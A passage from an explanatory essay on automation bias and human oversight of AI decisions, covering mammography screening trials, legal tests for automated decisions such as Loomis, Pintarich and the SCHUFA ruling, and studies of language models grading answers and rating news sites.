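If the radiologist instead sees the flags first and agrees with all of them, she marks all 1,048 women, and the chance that any one of them has cancer is still 5.2 percent. The record shows that the software and a radiologist both found the scan suspicious, but her reading adds no information about the woman, because the radiologist would have agreed with the flag whether or not the woman had cancer.

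Most real cases lie between these two. The radiologist may be honest and careful but mistake the same folds of skin as the software does for tumors. If she marks 80 percent of the flagged women who have cancer and 40 percent of those who don't, a flagged woman with cancer is only twice as likely to get a positive reading from her as one without.

| How she reads the flagged scans | Women with cancer she marks (of 54) | Healthy women she marks (of 994) | Chance of cancer if she marks a woman |
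|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees with every flag | 54 | 994 | 5.2% |
| She shares many of the software's mistakes | 43 | 398 | 9.8% |
| Her mistakes are unrelated to the software's | 43 | 99 | 30% |

A radiologist makes the second mistake that Agarwal and colleagues describe when she thinks her errors are unrelated to the software's, although they share many. She will then put the chance at 30 percent instead of 10. Hiding the flag keeps her from simply agreeing with it, but she and the software can still make the same error because they look at the same image. She is more likely to add something if she has information the software lacks, such as that the woman can feel a lump. That may be why the clinical history helped Agarwal's radiologists and the predictions did not.

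An independent reading is also useful when it is negative. In the first version of the example, the radiologist clears 11 flagged women who have cancer and 895 who don't, so a flagged woman she clears has only a 1.2 percent chance of cancer. That low chance is a reason to send the woman home, which a radiologist who agrees with every flag can never provide.

### Is the pair better than its better half?

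Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, used 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

This comparison is demanding. If a radiologist alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, the software alone gets 90 and the two together get 80, the combination counts as a failure even though the radiologist does much better than she did alone. The result is therefore a poor reason to refuse her the software, but a better reason to doubt that adding a person to an accurate machine improves its accuracy.

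According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work, combinations of people and AI were most promising when the people outperformed the AI to begin with, and in tasks that involved creating content. One likely reason for the first result is that whoever makes the final decision has to recognize when the other is wrong, and someone who is better at the task than the machine is more likely to do so.

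Sánchez recounts a trial of the chatbot model GPT-4 that fits this pattern. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, all with their usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A newer model might well score higher, but these physicians gained little from access to one that already did much better than they did. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but nobody measured this.

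Breast screening gives more encouraging results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI support. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower.

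Finding more cancers helps less if the extra ones are harmless and screening still misses the dangerous ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' goal of showing that AI support was at most 20 percent worse, but it did not show that AI support was better, because the interval includes a ratio of 1. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and in both groups 98.5 percent of the women without cancer got a correct negative result. The trial did not measure deaths from breast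 cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

Automation bias could still have caused some missed cancers in MASAI. As in the flight simulator, an aid can do more good than harm even if it causes some mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who were looking for torn knee ligaments. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

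MASAI also doesn't show that the radiologists weighed the software's marks as evidence. The trial changed both what they saw and how many of them read each exam, so part of the improvement may have come from sending second readers where they were most useful. A Korean study comes closer to isolating the effect of the marks because only one radiologist read each exam. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that includes both studies, reports that its radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The Korean study was not randomized, however.

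### Explanations and borrowed beliefs

A mark on a scan gives a radiologist something to look at, whereas a language model usually gives a conclusion and reasons for it in fluent prose. Those reasons can make the model's mistakes more convincing, though one might expect them to help people catch the mistakes.

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, center or right. The participants then saw GPT-4's answer with a brief or a detailed explanation and could change their own answer. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's answer matched the usual label for the publisher. The odds that a participant would switch answers were about three times higher with the detailed explanation than with the brief one.

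A conservative newspaper can print a neutral article, so an answer that differs from the publisher's label may still be correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the explanations misled people. But if an explanation raises readers' confidence equally whether or not the answer agrees with an outside standard, they can't use that added confidence to tell good answers from bad ones.

The explanation may also have little to do with how the machine reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many explanation tools only approximate the program's calculation after the fact, and that two tools can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. He suggests that checking a diagnosis written in fluent language takes much the same reasoning as making one, while checking a mark on a scan only requires looking at it. This would explain why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended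 diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea.

Knowing about the danger may not be enough protection. Another trial that Sánchez reviews involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

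*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) examines what happens after such a conversation ends. In *belief offloading*, people leave the forming or upkeep of their beliefs to the machine. Storing a phone number on a device, by contrast, offloads a memory that doesn't commit the person to anything. The paper gives three conditions for belief offloading: a person believes something because of how the system put it, reasons or acts on that belief, and continues to do so later. She may feel throughout that she made up her own mind.

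They imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket. She shops there for months and comes to think of herself as a Waitrose shopper. If she had started from her own values, she might have chosen a cheaper shop.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its three conditions for belief offloading also seem to fit much of what people learn from a good teacher, so it can't always be bad. The paper answers that a language model does more than pass on someone else's belief, because it puts together a view the user would not have produced on her own. But a good teacher does that too. A more useful test is whether the user can give and defend reasons for the belief. If her only reason is that the chatbot recommended it, she has accepted it as true but has not judged it in the full sense.

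Doctors who use AI may also lose skills. Polish researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after AI became routine at their clinics. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent after. Sánchez warns that other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, might explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it undermines the augmentation view over time, because doctors who find less on their own have less to compare with the machine's output.

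### What might help, and what it costs

Most of the reminders that researchers have tested had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Printing "Verify" next to each instruction did not reduce errors, and neither did training the students that they must check every instruction or giving them a second crew member. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. According to BrainFacts, reminding people in hiring that they were responsible for the final decision also made no difference.

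**Recording one's own view first.** A radiologist who enters her reading before the software's result appears can't simply copy it. The safety net in German breast screening works this way. The clinic can also count how often she changes her reading after seeing the result, and how often the change is correct.

It is less clear that her final decision improves. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read each case without AI before reading it with AI. They found no sign that this order affected diagnostic quality, though they were not testing it as a remedy. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate their belief in a claim numerically before seeing an AI answer, and many of them moved toward the answer afterwards.

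In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study that used software as a third reader, the two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. This kept their opinions more independent but takes a lot of their time. A clinic that wants full unaided readings of every scan loses most of the workload reduction seen in MASAI, and its consensus conference also has to discuss the exams that only the software flagged.

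People seem to benefit more from seeing evidence than from being given a conclusion. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, ratings on several separate factors helped people more than a single overall score. Clinical history helped in Agarwal's experiment, and marks on scans, which a radiologist can check for herself, have also been successful.

The drawback is that people then have to combine the evidence themselves, which they often do badly, as the doctors who rated the Hodgkin's biopsies did. If the software combines evidence better than the radiologist does, hiding its conclusion deprives her of its main strength. A clinic could avoid some of this loss by showing her the evidence first and the software's conclusion only after she has recorded her own.

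**Showing uncertainty.** The radiologists in Agarwal's study already saw probabilities instead of plain answers, and they did worse with the software's help in the cases where its predictions were uncertain. They should have kept their own view when they saw a number like 50 percent, but it seems to have led some of them to change it.

An AI's wording also affects how much people rely on it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people check an AI's claims and rely less on its mistakes. In their own experiment, however, detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed beliefs but led fewer people to reverse their position. A modest tone can therefore make an answer more persuasive, and a company could choose it for that reason. When the AI sounded unsure, people were more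 likely to move away from its position, sometimes because they had misunderstood it. Hedging can therefore lead people away from correct answers, and it is useful only if the AI sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should diagnose each case, based on accuracy and the cost of the radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the software alone. It was rarely the radiologist with the software's help. Many more patients would benefit from having both if radiologists correctly combined the software's advice with their own reading.

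The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued for a similar separation in a 2025 editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes one version, in which AI handles some scans by itself, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Some evidence suggests this could work in screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

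When the software handles scans alone, nobody judges those women's cases individually, so the clinic gives up the augmentation view's claim about conduct. Nobody is there to notice that a scar is missing or to ask about a lump. How much this matters depends on how often radiologists notice such things in the scans the clinic would hand over, which the clinic can check beforehand.

It also has to keep checking, because the software can change. A newer version of the program used in MASAI gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening in Norwegian records, while an older version gave it to 87.1 percent. A rule based on that score would therefore treat some women differently after an update. Having a doctor look at every output also does not ensure that anyone notices when a program works badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program meant to warn of sepsis,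 a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of the cases. The doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time and could not tell from any single alert how many patients it was missing.

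## When the law counts an output as a decision, 1978–2026

Many laws give people different rights depending on whether a person or a machine made a decision about them, even though a doctor who reviews every output of a machine may notice nothing wrong. Legislators and judges have therefore had to say when an output is a decision. Some have asked whether anyone reached a conclusion by reasoning, and others have asked how the output affected the person it was about. These tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same letter or score.

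### From France to Article 22

In January 1978 France enacted one of the first national laws on computers and personal data. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), set two rules for decisions that involve assessing human behavior. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that gave a profile of the person or their personality. Officials and private bodies could not use such processing as the *sole* basis. An employer could therefore consult a computer's profile of an applicant if something else also supported the decision, but a judge assessing a defendant's conduct could not base a decision on one. Another article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

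Like Weizenbaum two years earlier, the French parliament reserved certain questions for people, whether or not computers can judge. A computer could still work out how much tax somebody owed.

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the weaker rule to the other member states and changed what triggered it. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had warned in its 1992 explanation of a draft that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. The word "solely" did little to prevent this, because an official who always followed the computer could still say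 that the decision was partly hers.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the word "solely". It allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

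France kept its stricter rule for judges. *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), a committee amendment to the French data law, again barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behavior on automated profiling. For all other decisions, it replaced the 1978 test of whether the decision involved assessing behavior with a test of whether it had legal or significant effects.

### A score that may inform a sentence

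Wisconsin had no such rule when Eric Loomis challenged his sentence. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included results from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on similar people, and rates three kinds of risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

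The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools. The two sentences came to eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the score, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, and that the score described a group instead of him. He also objected to its use of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The court accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge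 had relied on his sex in choosing the sentence.

The court took the complaint about groups more seriously, and said that a sentence might violate a defendant's right to individualized sentencing if the score was the determining factor. Grove and Meehl would not have been persuaded, since anyone's estimate of whether Loomis will offend again, including the judge's, draws on what similar people have done. The court's better reason was that COMPAS predicts reoffending, while a sentence has other purposes too. One is to give a man the punishment he deserves for what he did, which doesn't depend on what similar people will do.

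Under the ruling, judges may consider a score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It also cannot be the determining factor in whether the person can be safely supervised in the community. The judge has to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS score must warn in writing, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

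Parts of the court's ruling are hard to reconcile. It lets judges use a low score as a factor in diverting an offender from prison. But if a judge spares one man prison because his score is low, and imprisons another who differs only in having a high score, the score has determined who goes to prison.

The distinction between informing and determining has a similar problem, because evidence that could never change the result would not inform anyone. On the most workable reading, the score may influence which sentence the judge chooses, but only among sentences that the other evidence is enough to justify.

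An appeal court still has to determine how the score affected the sentence. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he had used it to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, although at sentencing he had named it as one of his reasons for refusing probation. He may have been right, but he had seen the score before he passed sentence, and there was no record of what he would have done without it. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever warnings came with it.

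Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted more from the trial judge, writing in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* that a court considering such a tool must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. An appeal court could then examine that reasoning, though reasons that a judge composes after seeing a score may show only that she can defend the result.

### A tax letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him an account for about 1.16 million Australian dollars, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to an officer named Ian Celantano.

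Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to take to the bank. According to Celantano's note, he had asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered whether to waive the interest.

Celantano then typed details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer system generated a letter that went out under the printed name of a deputy commissioner. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it called a "payout figure" that included interest. The sum was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Celantano had not read the letter before it was sent, and later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter in lending him the money,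 and he paid on time.

The office kept charging interest, and its statements over the next two months showed a growing balance. In May 2015 it refused to waive the original interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. By August the figure was $361,222.47, and a deputy commissioner wrote that the December letter had been a mistake. In 2016 the office waived a small part of the interest, partly because it had misled Pintarich. He asked the courts to set that decision aside, arguing that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

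All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole account for $839,115.43. Two of them still ruled against him, holding that a decision needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay the tax. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much interest, and he had not decided anything about it, so nobody had made the decision described in the letter.

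Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter, and a typist's mistake had changed its meaning before he signed it unread, the office could hardly have claimed afterwards that it had made no decision. A court order counts as a decision even when it does not express what the judge intended, and there are procedures for correcting it. Kerr proposed asking whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano was doing his job. Kerr also thought that the majority's test was becoming outdated, because decisions without any human mental process were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

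Some arguments favour the majority's position, but they suggest that the office made a bad decision and should be able to correct it. The law allows the office to waive interest only if it is satisfied that certain conditions are met, for example that special circumstances would make a waiver fair, and nobody had considered whether Pintarich met them. It is also debatable whether a faulty template should cost the public more than $300,000. As Kerr noted, Australian law sometimes lets an authority remake a decision that was invalid from the start. The office chose not to argue this. To do so, it would have had to accept that it had apparently made a decision, and then show what was wrong with it.

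The case is a warning to defenders of the augmentation view, because it shows that denying that a machine decided anything protects people only if somebody has to take responsibility for what the machine sends out. They would be right that the letter system judged nothing. But the majority started from much the same point, that no person had thought about the interest, and concluded that the office was not bound. Celantano had not decided, the deputy commissioner whose name was on the letter had not considered the matter, and nobody claimed that the computer could decide anything. This left Pintarich with a loan, a large interest bill and an order to pay the office's legal costs of the appeal. His accountant had already told the office that he could not borrow any more. Kerr added that the bank might also have lent money it would otherwise have kept.

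The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that a senior tax official conceded to senators that the letter was not a good look and promised that people could rely on automatic letters in future. Woellner (2020), in *‘It is a bad look’*, accepts that the tax office may have been technically correct, but finds it harsh that the office did not use its discretion to waive interest when the error was its own.

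The majority had thought such cases unlikely to arise very often. Huggins doubts this, citing a journalist's 2017 list of 29 legal provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of officials. Those provisions partly solve the problem, because they make the computer's result count as the agency's decision whether or not anyone thought about it. No such provision covered Pintarich's letter. *Deliberation and automation* (2019) argues for a more general remedy, either interpreting existing principles in a flexible, modern way or developing new ones.

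### A credit score that was a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman identified in court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

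The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effects, the German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A bank employee may enter the final decision, but the score has usually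 determined it already.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, because it would have made no automated decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally would not know it. Pintarich had faced the same gap in protection, and the CJEU closed it by treating the score as a decision. An agency that produces such a score now breaks the law unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The same court later held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that an agency claiming trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

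According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, it is less clear that a score can be called a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. Oddly, the ruling means that the same score is a decision at a bank that follows it and information at a bank that treats it as a minor consideration, and the agency may not know how each bank uses it. But this seems accurate, and whether a mammography score is a decision also depends on how the clinic uses it.

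The word "strongly" is harder to define. Suppose two banks each refuse 96% of applicants with low scores. At the first, an employee sees the score and clicks "refuse". At the second, a loan officer studies the applicant's income and debts and writes down her view before opening the score, which she usually agrees with because it is a good predictor. Only the first bank draws strongly on the score, though the refusal rates are identical. A regulator could tell the banks apart by looking at cases in which the agency corrected an erroneous score and nothing else in the file changed. The correction would change the first bank's answers but few of the second's.

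Under this test of effects, Pintarich's letter would surely have been a decision, since he took out a large loan because of it. OQ wanted her score to count as a decision so that she could have it explained and challenge it, while Pintarich wanted the letter to count as one so that the office would have to honor it. Both would have lost under a rule that only a person's conclusion is a decision.

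### Recommendations a doctor can check

American medical law instead makes regulation depend partly on whether the user can judge the software's advice. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors has not counted as a medical device, so its makers need no clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it must support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation.

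The mammography software fails the first condition because it analyzes images, so it is still a device even if a radiologist can examine the patch herself. A program that uses a woman's age, family history and earlier biopsy results to suggest an extra scan might not count as a device, if its maker lets the doctor see the basis for the suggestion.

The FDA's guidance on such programs, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains what a doctor needs in order to understand why the software made a recommendation. She should be able to learn, in plain language, what the software is for, which information it used, how its logic works and what data its makers tested it on. She also needs time to use this information, so software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify for the exemption from the device rules. In the 2022 version, the agency held that the exemption covered software that offered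 several options, but not software that produced one specific answer. It relaxed this position in January 2026, saying that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

This change is sensible in one respect, since adding two bad options to a good one does not help anyone judge. But it also makes simply agreeing slightly easier, and the exemption requires only that the doctor be able to check the advice. Skitka's students could have checked their aid's instructions against the gauges, but many still followed the wrong instructions. A program used in the same way could still qualify and reach doctors without a regulator's review.

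A doctor can also review the basis of some programs' advice more fully than others'. If the software applies a published rule, such as offering an extra scan to women with a certain family history, she can look up the rule and decide whether it suits her patient. If a trained network produced the advice, she can read about its training data and error rate, which may help her judge how far to trust the program in general, but she can't follow the steps from her patient's record to the recommendation.

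### What counts as human involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

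An employee who clicks "refuse" on every low score would presumably fail this test, so an organization could no longer use those clicks to argue that its decisions were not "solely" automated. But the Act also now allows significant decisions to be made automatically on most ordinary legal grounds, unless they involve sensitive data, such as information about health. Organizations have to tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if asked.

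The European Commission proposed moving in a similar direction in November 2025. Its draft would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of situations in which organizations may decide automatically. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then refuse small loans by computer without first showing that its staff could not have read the applications. This proposal is separate from the EU's July 2026 changes to its AI Act. Unless the EU adopts the proposal, the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 stands.

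Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. A warning label might satisfy that last requirement, but printed reminders did not help the students in Skitka's study.

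Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd. As a rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately. This protects people better than a general duty to be careful, though both verifiers may misread the same blurred photograph.

The Act also considers effects when it sorts systems by risk. Programs that evaluate people's creditworthiness are normally high-risk. A program on the Act's list of sensitive uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. This exception does not cover programs that profile people, so the makers of a scoring program can't avoid Article 14 by saying, as SCHUFA did, that they only supply information. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027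 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

In Australia, pressure for reform came mostly from the "robodebt" scandal, in which a government program used automated calculations to demand money from people on welfare. In 2023 a royal commission recommended new legislation on automated decisions in government, and the attorney-general's department began consulting on a general framework the next year. Parliament has meanwhile amended the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organizations that the Act covers, including federal agencies, will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make using personal information, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The requirement also covers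 programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, so an agency cannot leave a program out just because an official approves the decision.

The amendment would not have helped Pintarich much. He might have learned from a privacy policy that the tax office used computers to prepare its letters, but the amendment does not make an agency honor a computer-generated letter that is wrong.

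## Whether language models judge, 2022–2026

Joseph Pintarich lost his case because the majority found that no person had reached the conclusion in the letter he received. They did not have to ask whether the computer had reached it, since the system only filled in a template. That question would be harder to avoid if a language model had written the letter, because a model could have compared the accountant's request with the legal conditions for waiving interest and produced a page of reasons for its answer. The public has been able to get reasons like these from a machine on almost any subject since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model.

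### How a model answers, and how it grades

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "The edge of the patch is irregular, so the radiologist should", it might give "recall" 40 percent and "order" 25 percent. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from a network with billions of adjustable weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the network predicts existing text well, then adjust them further so that it gives answers people rate highly.

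Developers also use these models to grade the answers of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. They usually call such a grader an "LLM (large language model) judge". In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers to questions, many about documents. Three human annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a correct reference answer, and the models made the same comparison.

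A grader that always scored 0.3 too low could still correlate perfectly with the annotators. Han and colleagues therefore also used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which counts how often two raters agree and allows for luck:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Here *A* is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90 percent of the answers and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

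The human annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Han and colleagues put 27 of the 54 models in their top tier. Of these, 23 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and four agreed slightly better, with kappas of up to 0.813. A model can agree with people better than they agree with one another without understanding the answers better than they do. When two people disagree, either may have lapsed, but a perfectly consistent grader disagrees with a person only when the person lapses or their standards differ. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they were modeled on for much the same reason.

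More capable models also didn't always agree more with the annotators. The chat version of GPT-5 correlated less with them (0.81) than Llama 3, a much older Meta model, did (0.88). The correlation alone doesn't show whether GPT-5 graded badly, was stricter than the annotators, or was right where they were wrong.

The models in this test had the correct answer in front of them. In JudgeBench, an earlier test mentioned by Han and colleagues, many strong graders did only slightly better than chance at picking the correct answer to hard problems in subjects such as math and coding. In medicine, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that how closely six models agreed with experts varied substantially with the task, the criterion and the wording of the instructions.

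Even perfect agreement would show only that the models evaluate well. A machine that marks multiple-choice exams agrees with the teacher every time, but nobody thinks it takes any answer to be false. Finding out whether a language model does more than this requires looking at how it arrives at its scores.

### Rating the news

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tried to do that with ratings of news sites. They used 1,188 English-language sites that NewsGuard had rated reliable and 1,098 that it had rated unreliable. NewsGuard is a company that rates sites by standards such as whether they correct errors and disclose their owners. The researchers gave six models the text of each homepage and, without defining "reliable", asked for a rating, a political label and keywords explaining the rating.

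The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. Some were much harsher than NewsGuard on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini classified 32 percent of them as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. These two models also classified as unreliable about three quarters of the sites that a second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, rated as having medium credibility. The models wrongly marked down reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

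The keywords the models gave for their ratings may explain this. Models often listed "local news" when they rated a site reliable, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" when they rated one unreliable. Loru and colleagues, who don't think the models are partisan, suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text. A model may therefore classify ordinary right-leaning journalism as conspiracy theory when the two share a vocabulary. A mammography network that learned to respond to one hospital's printed letter would be making a similar error.

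The researchers then gave the models only a site's web address. They measured the results by F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or puts the wrong things in it. Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the page, and GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of what looked like an assessment of the page could therefore have been recall of the site's reputation.

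This would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the models to notice when a respected site starts publishing nonsense, but it is weaker evidence that the models weren't making judgments. A media critic could rate many newspapers from their names alone because she remembers what she has learned about them. Her opinion would still be a judgment, though she ought to check it against recent issues.

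### The same procedure for people

For a closer comparison, Loru and colleagues had people and a model follow the same steps. Fifty participants assessed Italian news sites in a laboratory at Sapienza University in Rome. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them by importance, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and called the site reliable or unreliable. A chain of *agents* (here, copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with its own task) did the same. One agent chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five each scored the site on one criterion, and a last one gave the overall rating. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27 of the 37.

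The agents identified all the unreliable sites but also called many reliable ones unreliable. The people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Of the sites that people called reliable, the agents called 77 percent unreliable.

The agents and people both ranked factual accuracy first among the criteria. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership in the top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

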